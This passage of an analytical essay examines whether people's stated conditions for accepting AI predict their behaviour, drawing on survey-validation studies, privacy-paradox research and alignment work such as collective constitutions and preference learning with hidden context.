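People who keep using AI may still sincerely support regulating it, because one person who gives up ChatGPT loses a useful tool without bringing about a new law. Boycotts are a better test of support for conditions that a company can meet for each customer, such as not training on their chats. Even then, customers need an alternative, and all six developers in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* train on chats by default.

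Some users also wrongly believe their conditions have been met. Kwesi and colleagues cite research showing that many people think American health-privacy law protects what they tell a chatbot, although it doesn't cover most chatbots. Their use of chatbots therefore doesn't show that they accept weak protection, because they think they have strong protection.

People may also respond by using AI less, which a count of users doesn't show. Nirschl and colleagues surveyed 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT at work in early 2024. Those with greater privacy concerns used it less often and for fewer kinds of task. A headline adoption figure would include all of them, even those who were holding back. The sample didn't include people who had stayed away entirely.

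In the same survey, workers whose organisations had a policy on generative AI used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks, and concern reduced use mainly where there was no policy. We would expect this if some workers' acceptance depends on knowing what is allowed. But organisations may also write a policy because their staff already use ChatGPT for many tasks. Following the same workers before and after their employer introduced a policy would help to separate the two explanations. Some workers might not have been free to refuse ChatGPT, in which case their use reflects their employer's preferences more than their own.

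Driverless taxis can find enough paying passengers, as they do in some American cities, even though many people distrust them. In Britain, 75% of the public told the Ada Lovelace Institute they were concerned about driverless cars. But in a city of a million adults where 70% would never get in one, there are still 300,000 possible passengers, plenty for a fleet that gives 10,000 rides a day. To find out whether people abandon their stated conditions, researchers would have to survey residents about those conditions before the taxis arrive and then see which of the same residents ride.

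Passengers choose to ride in a driverless taxi, but a cyclist who shares the road with one has no setting or form for opting out, so we can't infer from her continued cycling that she accepts it.

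## Tests of stated preferences in other fields

Nobody seems to have asked a city's residents for their conditions before driverless taxis arrived and then recorded which of them rode. Researchers have come closer to such a test in other fields by comparing survey answers with votes, payments and disclosures of personal data. Few of them checked what the same people said against what they later did, but some asked questions that very closely matched a real decision.

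### Swiss votes on citizenship

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether individual immigrants should become citizens. Voters received a leaflet with brief details about each applicant, including age, sex, country of origin, education and language skills, and then accepted or rejected each one by secret ballot. These votes were almost a survey experiment with real consequences, because researchers know exactly what the voters read.

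Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, used the votes to check several kinds of survey experiment. In 2014, they recruited 1,979 citizens at random from the same municipalities and asked them to judge imaginary applicants with the same seven attributes. Each respondent saw the applicants in one of five formats, chosen at random. The main analysis covered people aged 30 or over who said they had voted in the old referendums. The researchers later repeated one format with students and staff at a university in Zurich.

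In the real votes, country of origin mattered most. Applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia had rejection rates 15 to 19 percentage points higher than similar applicants from the Netherlands. The table shows how far each survey's estimates were from the real effects of 21 such differences between applicants:

| Survey format | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Correlation with real votes |
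|---|---|---|---|
| Two applicants in a table, accept or reject each | 2 | 9 | 0.44 |
| Two applicants in a table, choose one | 4 | 21 | 0.34 |
| Two applicants in paragraphs, accept or reject each | 3 | 15 | 0.29 |
| One applicant in a table | 5 | 19 | 0.29 |
| One applicant in a paragraph | 4 | 17 | 0.26 |
| Two applicants, choose one (university sample) | 7 | 28 | 0.13 |

The best format reproduced the penalty for Turkish and Yugoslav applicants almost exactly. Its correlation of 0.44 is stronger than it seems, since even a model fitted to the votes themselves reached only 0.58. The single paragraph looked most like the real leaflet, but responses to it showed no statistically significant effect of origin. Inattention is the likely reason, since 72% of people who saw single paragraphs accepted every applicant, compared with 56% of those who saw the best format.

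But even the best format underestimated how often voters would reject applicants. It implied that they would reject 21% of the real applicants, and they rejected 37%. The survey did correctly identify what made people more or less willing to accept an applicant. If the same is true of choice experiments on AI, the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues is a decent guide to which safeguards matter most to job seekers, but not to how many would apply to a company that used AI screening.

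There are two reasons to expect AI experiments to predict behaviour less accurately than the best Swiss format. First, Wang and colleagues made respondents choose one of two options, as did Lundgren and Tallberg. In Switzerland, that format exaggerated the advantage of applicants born in the country by 21 points. Second, the failure of the university sample shows that accuracy depends heavily on who answers. Wang and colleagues surveyed job seekers, who may well face AI screening, but an online panel can still differ from job seekers in general.

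Survey experiments don't always match behaviour this well. The results of a survey experiment on hiring didn't correspond well with those of a field experiment on the same kind of decision, even after the researchers removed respondents who had made little effort or given socially desirable answers. The Swiss referendums were unusually easy to imitate in a survey because a short leaflet contained nearly everything that voters knew about an applicant.

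### Imagined payments and downloads

To measure hypothetical bias in payments, economists compare what people say they would pay for something with what they pay when the money is real. *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) combined 77 such studies and found that hypothetical payments were 21% higher than real ones on average. In other estimates, hypothetical payments range from a median of 1.35 times the real ones to about double.

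Schmidt and Bijmolt also found that the bias was greater for more valuable products and for specialty goods. Indirect methods such as conjoint analysis overstated real payments by more than direct questions did, although marketers tend to assume the opposite. Zou used an indirect method, inferring from choices between imaginary plans that users would pay $11.20 a month to keep people from reviewing their AI conversations. Reducing that estimate by the average bias gives about $9.26, but the bias of an indirect method is probably larger than average.

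Such a correction needn't change the ranking of features. People may care less about a dollar when they don't have to spend it, which would make the price coefficient in Zou's model (the effect of an extra dollar) too close to zero. If spending real money changed the illustrative coefficient from −0.04 to −0.05, the value of avoiding human review would fall by a fifth, from $11.25 to $9. The value of avoiding training or advertising would also fall by a fifth, so human review would still be what users most wanted to avoid.

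*Understanding Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) analysed 131 studies and found that choice experiments were associated with less bias, which seems to contradict Schmidt and Bijmolt. The disagreement may come from what people were valuing. Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at consumer goods, for which most people can name a sensible price. A direct question about the value of a wetland is much harder to answer, so choosing between options may help more there. Rules for AI are hard to price in the same way, whereas a monthly AI subscription is closer to a consumer good.

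Researchers can also reduce the bias by changing how they ask. Penn and Hu found that it helped to warn people that respondents tend to overstate what they would pay, to convince them that their answers will have consequences, and to ask afterwards how certain they are. According to Quality Assurance Magazine's *Consumer spending surveys may not tell real story*, convincing people that their answers would matter closed 95% of the gap between imagined and real spending. An AI company could do this by telling users that their answers will help set the price of a plan without training, if that is true.

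Contact-tracing apps, which warned people that they had been near someone with COVID-19, show a similar gap for a decision that didn't cost money. In March 2020, Altmann and colleagues described such an app to nearly 6,000 adults in five countries, including Britain, and about three-quarters said they would probably or definitely install it. Support was strong for both voluntary download and automatic installation. Wymant and colleagues later estimated that about 28% of the population of England and Wales regularly used the app launched there that September. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the population includes children and people without a suitable phone, and the first wave of the pandemic had passed by then. The government offered only the voluntary download, so we can't tell from its uptake whether people would have kept an automatically installed app.

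### When payment lowers acceptance

The economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee found that Swiss residents were less willing to accept a nuclear waste site nearby when offered compensation, although economic theory suggests that payment should make people more willing. According to Solving for Pattern's *Crowding-out* (2013), a blog post about their 1997 paper, 50.8% of 305 residents were willing to accept the site without payment, but only 24.6% were willing when the question included an offer of money. In another survey, of 206 residents, willingness fell from 41.0% to 27.4%. The size of the offer made no difference.

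Frey and Oberholzer-Gee call their explanation motivation crowding-out. A resident may accept the site because the waste has to go somewhere and she feels it is her duty as a citizen. If she is then offered money, she may start to think of the site as a deal, decide that it is a bad one, and withdraw the acceptance she had given without payment.

There are other explanations. An offer of several thousand dollars may make people suspect that the site is more dangerous than they had thought. Some may refuse because they don't want to look as if they can be bought, and others because they hope for a better offer. Nobody in these surveys received money, so we can't tell how many would have turned it down.

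A much larger German experiment found a similar effect, but a far smaller one. Simora (2017), in *The Effect of Financial Compensation on the Acceptance of Power Lines*, analysed 6,568 votes in an imaginary referendum on new power lines near respondents' homes. Some people learned that each household would receive a yearly payment, some that their community would receive one for each household, and the rest heard nothing about money. These are the percentages who voted for the power lines:

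| Yearly payment per household | Paid to the household | Paid to the community |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.8% | 66.8% |
| €100 | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| €250 | 61.4% | 64.6% |
| €500 | 64.4% | 67.7% |

Only the household payments of €100 and €250 had a statistically significant effect. Together, the three household payments reduced support by about 4 points, compared with 26 points in the first Swiss survey. The sums were smaller and power lines are less frightening than nuclear waste, which may explain part of the difference. The community payments may have had no effect because the law required communities to spend them on conservation, so residents wouldn't have received the money themselves.

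Simora advised policymakers not to use payments to reduce local opposition. The published version, *Do financial incentives increase the acceptance of power lines?* (Simora, Frondel and Vance, 2020), says more cautiously that personal payments "may have a negative effect", and gives crowding-out and the fear of hidden harm as possible reasons. The caution is sensible, because Simora notes that people usually overstate how much compensation they need. Real payments might therefore win over some of the people who refused hypothetical ones.

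Other research on nuclear waste is divided about whether payment helps. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues surveyed 1,001 Nevadans for *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada* (1990) and found that yearly payments did not significantly reduce opposition. Willingness to accept the site depended more on the risk to future generations and on trust in the Department of Energy, so they suggested strict federal standards and local control instead. But the randomised experiment in *Nuclear waste in my backyard* (Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues, 2022) found that economic incentives made people less likely to withdraw their support for nuclear power when they might have to live near the waste.

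Many people also accept such sites without expecting to profit. gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* (2024) found that majorities across Switzerland and in the affected region were willing to have a waste site in their own area, although only a minority expected economic benefits for the host region. Most respondents trusted experts to find a technical solution. Nagra, which is responsible for disposing of the waste, commissioned the poll, so the result calls for some caution.

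The best evidence that crowding-out affects behaviour comes from charities. *Demotivating incentives and motivation crowding out in charitable giving* (Chao, 2017) found that offering donors a thank-you gift made them less likely to give, and a 2024 replication succeeded. A thank-you gift doesn't suggest danger, so fear of hidden harm can't explain this result. That fear could still explain most of the effect for nuclear waste or power lines. Researchers could test this by telling half of the residents that the law sets the same payment for every site, however safe. If payment lowered acceptance only among the other half, its effect would probably come from what it suggests about the risk.

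Payment is most likely to crowd out contributions to AI training when people are already willing to contribute for free. Of the artists whom Lovato and colleagues surveyed, 82 would donate the use of their art, and nine in ten users of the Swiss ballot chatbot chose to donate their conversations. A small fee might put some of them off, but it is unlikely to deter a novelist who already sees her books as a source of income, because she didn't think of their use as a gift. Residents may feel no duty to host a data centre, but a large rebate from the developer could still make them suspect that something is wrong with the building.

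### Is the privacy paradox a paradox?

The privacy paradox is the reported gap between people's concern for privacy and how readily they give up their data. Cofone cites an experiment in which nearly 90% of respondents were highly concerned about privacy, but nearly 90% agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card. At least three-quarters of respondents must therefore have been highly concerned and still agreed to give these details.

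Cofone argues that people can value their privacy and still rationally disclose their data, so "paradox" is the wrong word. The benefit of disclosure is immediate, while any harm comes later and has an unknown probability. A shopper can't know who will buy her address, whether somebody will steal it or what it will reveal when combined with other data. If she gives the possible harm little weight because it is uncertain, her behaviour needn't contradict what she says about privacy.

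Cofone treats temptation as the main alternative to uncertainty in explaining why people give up their data. Somebody who can't resist giving up data for a reward should want to commit to privacy in advance, while somebody who is uncertain should want to postpone the decision until she knows more. In Cofone's voucher experiment, 10% gave up a dollar to commit to the private option and 14% did so to wait. He concludes that uncertainty explains more than temptation, and that the law should make companies disclose more and let people withdraw their data later.

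The difference between 10% and 14% could easily be due to chance, as each group had only about 120 people. Most participants wouldn't pay for either option, and Cofone acknowledges that people who don't understand why they disclose data would behave the same way. His experiment is therefore weak evidence about what drives the majority. It also isn't clear why uncertainty should make people disclose more, since a cautious person who doesn't know what a company will do with her data has a good reason to keep it to herself.

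The strongest reply to Cofone comes from the gift-card experiment at the Pittsburgh shopping mall, where the card women started with had a large effect on which one they ended up with. They all had the same information, so uncertainty can't explain the difference. Cofone is right that disclosing information doesn't prove people's concern is fake, but his explanation leaves out how strongly a starting position or default can influence them.

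### Five explanations of the gap

Uncertainty about future harm is one of at least five reasons why people might accept an AI system that doesn't meet their stated conditions. They may not have meant what they said, they may not know how the system works, a default or a few extra clicks may have decided for them, or they may have nowhere else to go. Each explanation predicts that a different change would affect behaviour:

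| Explanation | What to change | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People don't mean what they say | Make refusal free, easy and well explained | Most still accept |
| They lack information | Tell a random half what the system does | The informed half refuse more often |
| Defaults and small costs dominate | Change the default or remove clicks, with the same information | Refusals rise |
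| They have no real alternative | Offer an equally good service that meets the condition | People switch to it |
| They couldn't foresee the harm | Ask again once the consequences are known | People who accepted now refuse |

Cofone describes a privacy experiment with two otherwise identical shops, one of which asked for more sensitive information. When their prices were equal, customers showed no preference, even though protecting their data would have cost them nothing extra. They may have been unaware of the difference rather than indifferent to privacy. Cofone also cites research in which shoppers paid more for privacy when the shops' policies were easy to see.

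Lack of information and unforeseeable harm call for different remedies. A company knows whether it trains on users' conversations and could tell them today, so disclosure is enough for a chatbot user. A photographer also needs a way to change her mind, because nobody could have told her in 2018 exactly what image generators would do to her income. The stronger reaction on Unsplash after such generators became widely available fits unforeseen harm, though competition may also have played a part.

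Several explanations can apply to the same person, so researchers should test changes together as well as separately. Suppose that 100 users of an AI assistant say they would refuse to let it train on their conversations, but only 15 have opted out. Telling another 100 such users about the policy might raise the number to 30, and letting users refuse with a single click might also raise it to 30. If doing both raised it to 80, at least 35 of the 100 would have needed both changes to opt out. Testing the changes only separately would have wrongly suggested that neither mattered much.

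The 20 who still didn't refuse would be the people most likely not to have meant what they said. But some of them might think the company would train on their conversations anyway, as many of the chatbot users surveyed by Kwesi and colleagues did. Researchers could check this by having an independent auditor confirm that the setting works and then offering the choice again.

### Which stated conditions predict behaviour

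A stated condition is a better guide to behaviour when it concerns a specific act. A general worry about privacy doesn't settle whether to use a loyalty card, and Cofone notes that the legal scholar Daniel Solove sees the privacy paradox as a confusion between general attitudes and particular decisions. The Swiss survey predicted behaviour much better because respondents made the same kind of decision as the voters. Asking a novelist whether AI companies should get consent is as general as asking a shopper about privacy. Asking whether she would license one named book to one company for three years would be more useful.

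The question should also state what people would give up. People overstate what they would pay even when they know the price, so their answers are presumably even less reliable when the question omits it. This is harder to apply to AI than to groceries, because people who refuse AI often lose something other than money. A worker who refuses to use ChatGPT, for example, may fall behind her colleagues. A survey can describe such a loss, but respondents may find it hard to imagine how much they would mind.

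People probably also predict their choices better when those choices are familiar. The Swiss respondents had voted on real applicants before, and hypothetical bias is larger for specialty goods, which people seldom buy. Regular chatbot users should therefore be fairly good at predicting whether they would pay for a plan without training. Predictions about an AI agent that manages their money deserve less confidence, and the conditions people set for superhuman AI deserve even less, because nobody has ever had to decide whether to accept it.

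Keeping the time between a survey and the behaviour short matters most when opinions are changing. The Swiss survey came more than ten years after the last referendum and still matched the votes, but attitudes to immigration in those municipalities had been fairly stable. Attitudes to AI have not been stable. American voters' support for building data centres fell sharply in little more than a year, so a developer that surveys a town before applying for permission should survey it again before starting to build.

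## Experiments in aligning AI with what people say and what they choose

An AI agent that books flights or answers emails for a person can learn what they want from their instructions or past choices, but either can leave out a condition. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, describe a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. She wanted the cheapest flight only if the journey was bearable, but she didn't think to say so.

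### Instructions or past choices

Ellis and Huang tested both sources of information with 267 Americans. Each participant chose between two lotteries 13 times, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would make similar choices for them, and later made 13 new choices. The researchers gave each person's earlier choices to one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 and the written instructions to another, then counted how many of the new choices each copy predicted correctly. A randomly drawn decision by the participant or an agent determined the bonus, so vague instructions could cost participants money.

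| What the model received | New choices it predicted |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| The person's 13 choices | 74% |

The model predicted 65% of choices correctly with no information about the person. Instructions raised that by 6 percentage points, and past choices raised it by 9. Two past choices improved accuracy as much as the instructions did, provided the choices came from the harder questions.

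Past choices did better mainly because people wrote poor instructions. When Claude wrote instructions from a person's choices, they worked about as well as the choices themselves, so people's preferences could be put into words. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own. An agent could perhaps draft instructions from a few choices and let the user correct them. This would depend on the quality of the drafts, because instructions written by another model, GPT-5.4, did no better than people's own.

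Participants were poor judges of which agent served them better. When asked to pick one of the two agents to act for them, 82% picked one that they expected to do at least as well as the other. But among people for whom one agent did better, only 56% picked it, which is not significantly more than chance. Those who picked the agent with their instructions expected it to do better than the other agent, but on average it did worse.

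Choices gave more accurate predictions for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, with a tie for the rest. These shares are less reliable than the averages, because one extra correct prediction out of 13 was enough to put someone in either group. With another 13 lotteries, some people would probably have switched groups. This partly excuses participants for not foreseeing which source would work better for them, since nobody can foresee a difference that comes down to luck on one question.

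The experiment also favoured choices over written statements, because Ellis and Huang judged both agents by how well they predicted more choices of the same kind. If someone wrote that she wanted to take fewer risks than usual, an agent that obeyed her would lose points whenever she went back to her old habits. Accuracy scores can't settle whether the agent should obey her, because that depends on which preferences ought to count.

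Another weakness of past choices, which lotteries don't expose, is that they can reveal a condition only if one of the options broke it. A traveller who has never been offered a 20-hour layover has made no choice that shows she would refuse one, but she could rule it out in a sentence. An agent could use both instructions and past choices, but it would need a way to handle conflicts between them. When Ellis and Huang gave models both, and they pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Users who switch models may therefore unknowingly change how much their instructions count.

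### Stated priorities and ratings of answers

Chatbot answers can differ in many more ways than lotteries, which differ only in their payments and probabilities. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied such answers in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, using PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first rated how important it was to them that AI be factual, safe, creative and so on, then held about six conversations each. In each conversation, up to four language models answered the same opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The analysis covers 1,396 people, seven qualities and 29,347 answers.

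If people's priorities match their ratings, those who care most about safety should reward safer answers more than other people do. To test this, Chen and colleagues measured how safe, factual or creative each answer was, and the result depended heavily on the method they used.

The analysis began with features that a computer can count, such as cautionary phrases for safety, and numbers and capitalised words for factuality. People who gave a quality higher priority hardly rewarded the matching feature any more than others did. The average effect was 0.09 points on the 100-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.25).

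The researchers also measured each quality by how other participants had perceived the model that wrote the answer, and found an average effect of 0.93 points. For instance, people who prioritised factuality tended to give relatively high scores to models that others found factual. The effect disappeared when the researchers deliberately matched priorities with the wrong qualities, so people weren't simply rewarding models that were good at everything.

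Most of the text features were poor measures of what people perceived. For example, people did not see answers with more cautionary phrases as safer. The near-zero result for these features therefore doesn't show that people misreported their priorities. Length, which the survey never mentioned, had the strongest link to ratings of any feature. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher. A developer that trains a model on such ratings may partly be training it to write at length.

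People's specific requests were a better guide to their preferences on answer length than their general priorities were. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations favoured longer answers less in later ones. This fits evidence on privacy and voting that people's statements predict their behaviour better when the statements concern a specific act.

### Why this says little about one person

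A model that treated everyone alike was 65.8% accurate at predicting which of two answers a person would score higher. Adding the person's stated priorities did not detectably improve accuracy. The most useful personal information, such as their written comments on other conversations, raised accuracy by only 0.13 percentage points. A better model of people in general, with no personal information, raised it by 1.11 points.

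One reason is that the link between priorities and ratings, though real, is small. It amounted to less than a point on average, while one person's scores for answers to the same message typically spanned 52 points. Almost all of a person's preference for one answer over another must therefore come from something else. The link also concerns a model's general reputation for a quality, and a particular answer may fall short of that reputation.

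Learning from a person's own ratings would avoid the problem of vague priorities, but six conversations are too few. Chen and colleagues found that people do differ consistently in how much they value length and some other features. Yet when they estimated these preferences separately from two halves of a person's conversations, the estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. Simulated data with realistic differences between people gave similarly low correlations. PRISM-X, which they cite, brought back 530 of the participants two years later and found that training a model on one person's preferences was only slightly better than training it on everyone's.

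Two choices were enough in the lottery experiment because the options varied in a few known ways and most people's choices were fairly predictable. Conditions for accepting AI are probably closer to the chatbot case. A user who stays with one assistant and leaves another may be reacting to privacy policy, price or tone, and researchers can't tell which from a handful of such decisions.

Asking people for their reasons can clarify what their choices mean. In *Beyond Preferences*, Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026) describe a person who preferred the longer of two replies to a message full of nonsense words. Her choice suggests that she wanted more detail, but she said the shorter reply sounded dismissive. Bell and colleagues used such reasons, together with people's general statements about AI, to write a list of principles for a language model. People preferred this list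 to one inferred from choices alone. Because the list drew on both reasons and general statements, the comparison can't show which of the two made the difference.

People also mentioned safety and fairness much more often in their general statements than in their reasons for particular choices. Bell and colleagues explain that principles a model already follows rarely come up when people compare its answers. Such comparisons can miss a necessary condition for the same reason.

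### Turning public input into principles

Some developers write down the principles their models should follow, and a few have asked the public to help. In constitutional AI, a method developed by Anthropic, a model judges possible answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution, and the developer uses those judgements for training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 exercise in which 1,002 Americans helped write such a list. Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave, and could add their own.

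The researchers used voting patterns to divide participants into two opinion groups, A and B. They then scored each statement s by multiplying the estimated chances that a member of each group would agree with it:

$$GAC(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid A, s) \times P(\text{agree} \mid B, s)$$

GAC stands for group-aware consensus. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed with a statement, it scored 0.72 and just missed the cut-off of 0.723. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the process a kind of majority rule, but a statement needed the support of at least 72% of each group. Even so, a statement that 10% of each group found completely unacceptable could pass easily, with a score of 0.81.

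The votes recorded agreement but not the conditions attached to it. A participant who supported a rule except in one case had to agree, disagree or pass. She could propose a version with that exception, but her vote on the original rule would still count as unconditional.

The researchers then reworded the successful statements as instructions for choosing between answers. One statement, which they had supplied themselves as an example, was that the AI should never provide information unless it was very confident that it was valid. In the final list, this became an instruction to choose the answer "least likely" to provide information without high confidence. A model can follow the new version and still choose a dubious claim if the alternative is more dubious, whereas the original required it to withhold both.

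Principles in this format could include conditions. Under Anthropic's own list, the model was not to offer medical advice but could discuss general questions about medicine. One of the 75 public principles also kept its condition, that the model should ask for clarification if it was unsure of the question. But the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. The public list favours answers that are as helpful as possible and answers that respect privacy, with no indication of when one should take priority over the other.

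The researchers removed statements from the list that a constitution couldn't put into effect, such as a demand that the AI report illegal activity. The same rule would have excluded any condition on the developer, such as a demand that the company pay authors for training data. A constitution like this can therefore describe how people want a chatbot to answer, but not the conditions on which they accept its existence.

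The model trained on the public's list showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's list, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. However, Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether the model followed its principles, so even if the list had contained more conditions, they couldn't have said whether the model respected them.

### OpenAI's rankings and criteria

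OpenAI asked people to judge examples instead of rules. In *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four possible answers to a series of sensitive requests. OpenAI had a language model rank the same answers according to the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. People agreed with the model's ranking about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

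The 80% is an agreement score and, much like the votes on Anthropic's statements, it leaves out people's conditions. A person may rank a frank sexual answer first on the assumption that the user is an adult. OpenAI acknowledges that participants didn't weigh trade-offs such as the one between erotica and children's safety. But participants also explained their rankings in their own words, so they could state conditions there. OpenAI used these explanations to draft changes to the Model Spec and adopted some of them. It didn't check the final wording with participants, so they had no chance to object if a draft left out their conditions.

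A follow-up used the criteria that participants had rated or written for each request. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, published these in a full version, with about 15 criteria per request, and a short version, usually with the four most popular compatible ones. Participants had rated criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), so the full version records how strongly people felt as well as what they wanted. It also preserves some conditions that the short version loses:

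| Request | Condition in the full version | Closest criterion in the short version |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a universal basic income would help the US economy | Stay neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming | Present thorough pros and cons |
| Economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal | Leave out moral or religious comments unless asked | Keep a neutral tone, without praise or condemnation |

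These are two of the examples that Hitzig and colleagues print, but they have released both versions for all 986 requests, so researchers could count how often this happens. But a count wouldn't show how many participants would have supported a lost condition, because they never saw each other's criteria.

More worryingly, a test of accuracy wouldn't reveal the loss. Both versions correctly predicted which of two new answers a person would prefer a little over 60% of the time. We should expect similar scores if conditions matter only occasionally. Someone who wants the AI always to be neutral and someone who wants it to be neutral unless the evidence is overwhelming will like the same answers to most questions. They disagree when the evidence is overwhelming, and a test with few such cases will barely detect the difference. Researchers could fix this by writing pairs of requests that differ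 only in whether they meet the condition.

It is also unclear how much influence these projects have had. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that developers don't seem to have meaningfully adopted democratic methods of alignment and that they have little incentive to give up control. That is slightly too harsh on OpenAI, which did change its Model Spec, though it decided which proposals to accept.

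A newer proposal, *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026), would at least record disagreement by marking each provision of a national AI model's constitution as settled, contested or deliberately left open. Contested provisions would include the minority's wording alongside the majority's. This could preserve a condition that a particular community insists on. But a provision counts as contested only if the disagreement comes from a group rather than from separate individuals, so a condition held by one person in ten across the whole population might still disappear. Beltoft and colleagues have tested the process only in a computer simulation, where it withstood 50% of citizens acting in bad faith as long as 75% of the deciding committee acted in good faith.

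### Can simulated people replace survey respondents?

Surveys are slow and expensive, so some researchers have language models answer as if they were particular people. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well this works for privacy. It used 9,400 answers from 1,000 people in five earlier studies, mostly about what they share with chatbots or would let AI systems do with their data. Nine language models predicted each answer from what the person had said about their experience with AI, their general attitudes to privacy and, where available, their age, gender and education.

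The best model correctly predicted people's answers on a five-point scale 40.4% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, but models given no information about the person already scored about 35%. Personal information therefore helped only a little, and neither larger models nor more reasoning made much difference. Predictions had to match exactly, so "often" counted as wrong when the person had answered "usually".

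General attitudes to privacy often predicted answers less well than experience with AI did. Flemings and Annavaram attribute this to the privacy paradox, but their data can't really show a gap between what people say and what they do. They measured behaviour mostly through more survey questions, such as how often people share their name or email address with a chatbot. The gap they found is between general attitudes and answers to specific questions, and the models would still have to be tested on predicting what people actually do.

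Without personal information, the models tended to default to an average user. Their predictions were right about 40% of the time for people with moderate concern and moderate experience, but 34% of the time for the most concerned. Errors about the most concerned matter most for studying conditional acceptance, because a public simulated this way could easily miss the people with the strictest conditions. Personal information improved predictions for these people, but researchers would have to survey them to get it.

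Simulations might still estimate national percentages well, because errors about individuals can cancel out, but PrivacySim didn't test this. Simulations would be less useful for working out which combination of conditions a particular person requires. Flemings and Annavaram recommend using them for cheap tests early in a product's design, then studying real people closer to its release. For example, a company could use a simulation to find a confusing question about training on chats before asking its users whether they would leave.

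## How an alignment target can represent a conditional preference

An alignment target is the set of preferences, values or principles that developers train an AI system to follow. Projects that turn public input into such a target have often dropped the conditions people attached to their preferences. A better target could keep some of these conditions, but training a model cannot satisfy those that concern the company behind it.

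### What training can't deliver

Suppose a woman will use a chatbot only if it says that it is an AI. The developer can train it to say so. But if she will let the company train on her novel only for a fee, training the chatbot doesn't help, because the chatbot can't pay her. Many conditions need something from both the model and the people around it:

| Condition | What developers can train a model to do | What people and institutions must do |
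|---|---|---|
| The system says it is an AI | Say so | Leave the statement in the product |
| A human makes the final decision | Wait for approval | Employ somebody with the time and power to say no |
| An independent auditor checks the system | Answer the auditor's questions accurately | Appoint the auditor and publish the findings |
| The developer pays authors | Almost nothing | Pay them, and give them a way to enforce payment |

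A model that always waits for approval gives nobody control if the person in charge clicks "yes" without reading, which is roughly what participants in Nesta's workshops feared. Writing "respect creators" into a model's principles won't satisfy authors who want to be paid.

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* that a model can follow its operator's intentions perfectly and still do harm if the operator's goals clash with other people's. They want AI systems and institutions to change together, partly because goals change as they pass from one institution to the next. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement metric for a recommender system, then a count of daily users for the company, then quarterly revenue for the market. Consent could easily change in the same way. A company could record "authors agreed" as "authors did not object",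 then report it to investors as "no lawsuits".

### Storing "yes, if" as "yes"

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and the developer trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when people's preferences depend on something missing from the data, which the paper calls hidden context. Its example is an imagined chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which harms the students who need it.

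In their notation, a person's utility u(a, z) depends on an option a and the hidden context z. The data show only how often people choose option a over option b, averaged over all contexts:

$$p(a,b) = E_z[O(a,b,z)]$$

Here O is 1 if the person prefers a in context z, 0 if she prefers b, and ½ if she is indifferent. The reward model learns a score for a that does not depend on z.

Preference data can omit the condition a preference depends on. Suppose a novelist values AI training on her book at 1 if the developer pays her and at −9 if it doesn't, and values no training at 0. A survey asks 100 novelists like her to choose between training and no training. Of these, 80 read that the developer will pay a fee and 20 read that it won't. All of them answer sincerely, so 80 choose training. If the dataset doesn't record which version each novelist read, a reward model fitted to it will score training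 above no training even when there is no fee.

Now suppose that the developer ends up paying in 80% of cases. The novelist's average outcome depends on what the target stores:

| Stored answer | What the developer does | Average value to the novelist |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | Always trains | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−9) = −1 |
| "No" | Never trains | 0 |
| "Yes, if you pay me" | Trains only when it pays | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8 |

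Storing her answer as "yes" leaves her worse off than if she had refused outright. More generally, a target that can respond to circumstances never does worse on average than one that can't:

$$E_c\left[\max_a u(a,c)\right] \geq \max_a E_c\left[u(a,c)\right]$$

On the left, the developer learns the circumstances c before it chooses an action a. On the right, it must choose one action for all circumstances.

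Part of the novelist's loss arises because the reward model ignores how strongly she feels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this type of model ranks options by their Borda count, the average chance that people prefer an option to the alternatives, so a mild preference counts as much as a strong one. A model that learned average utility instead would score training at −1 and correctly reject it. But the novelist would still not get the 0.8 she could have had if the target had kept her condition.

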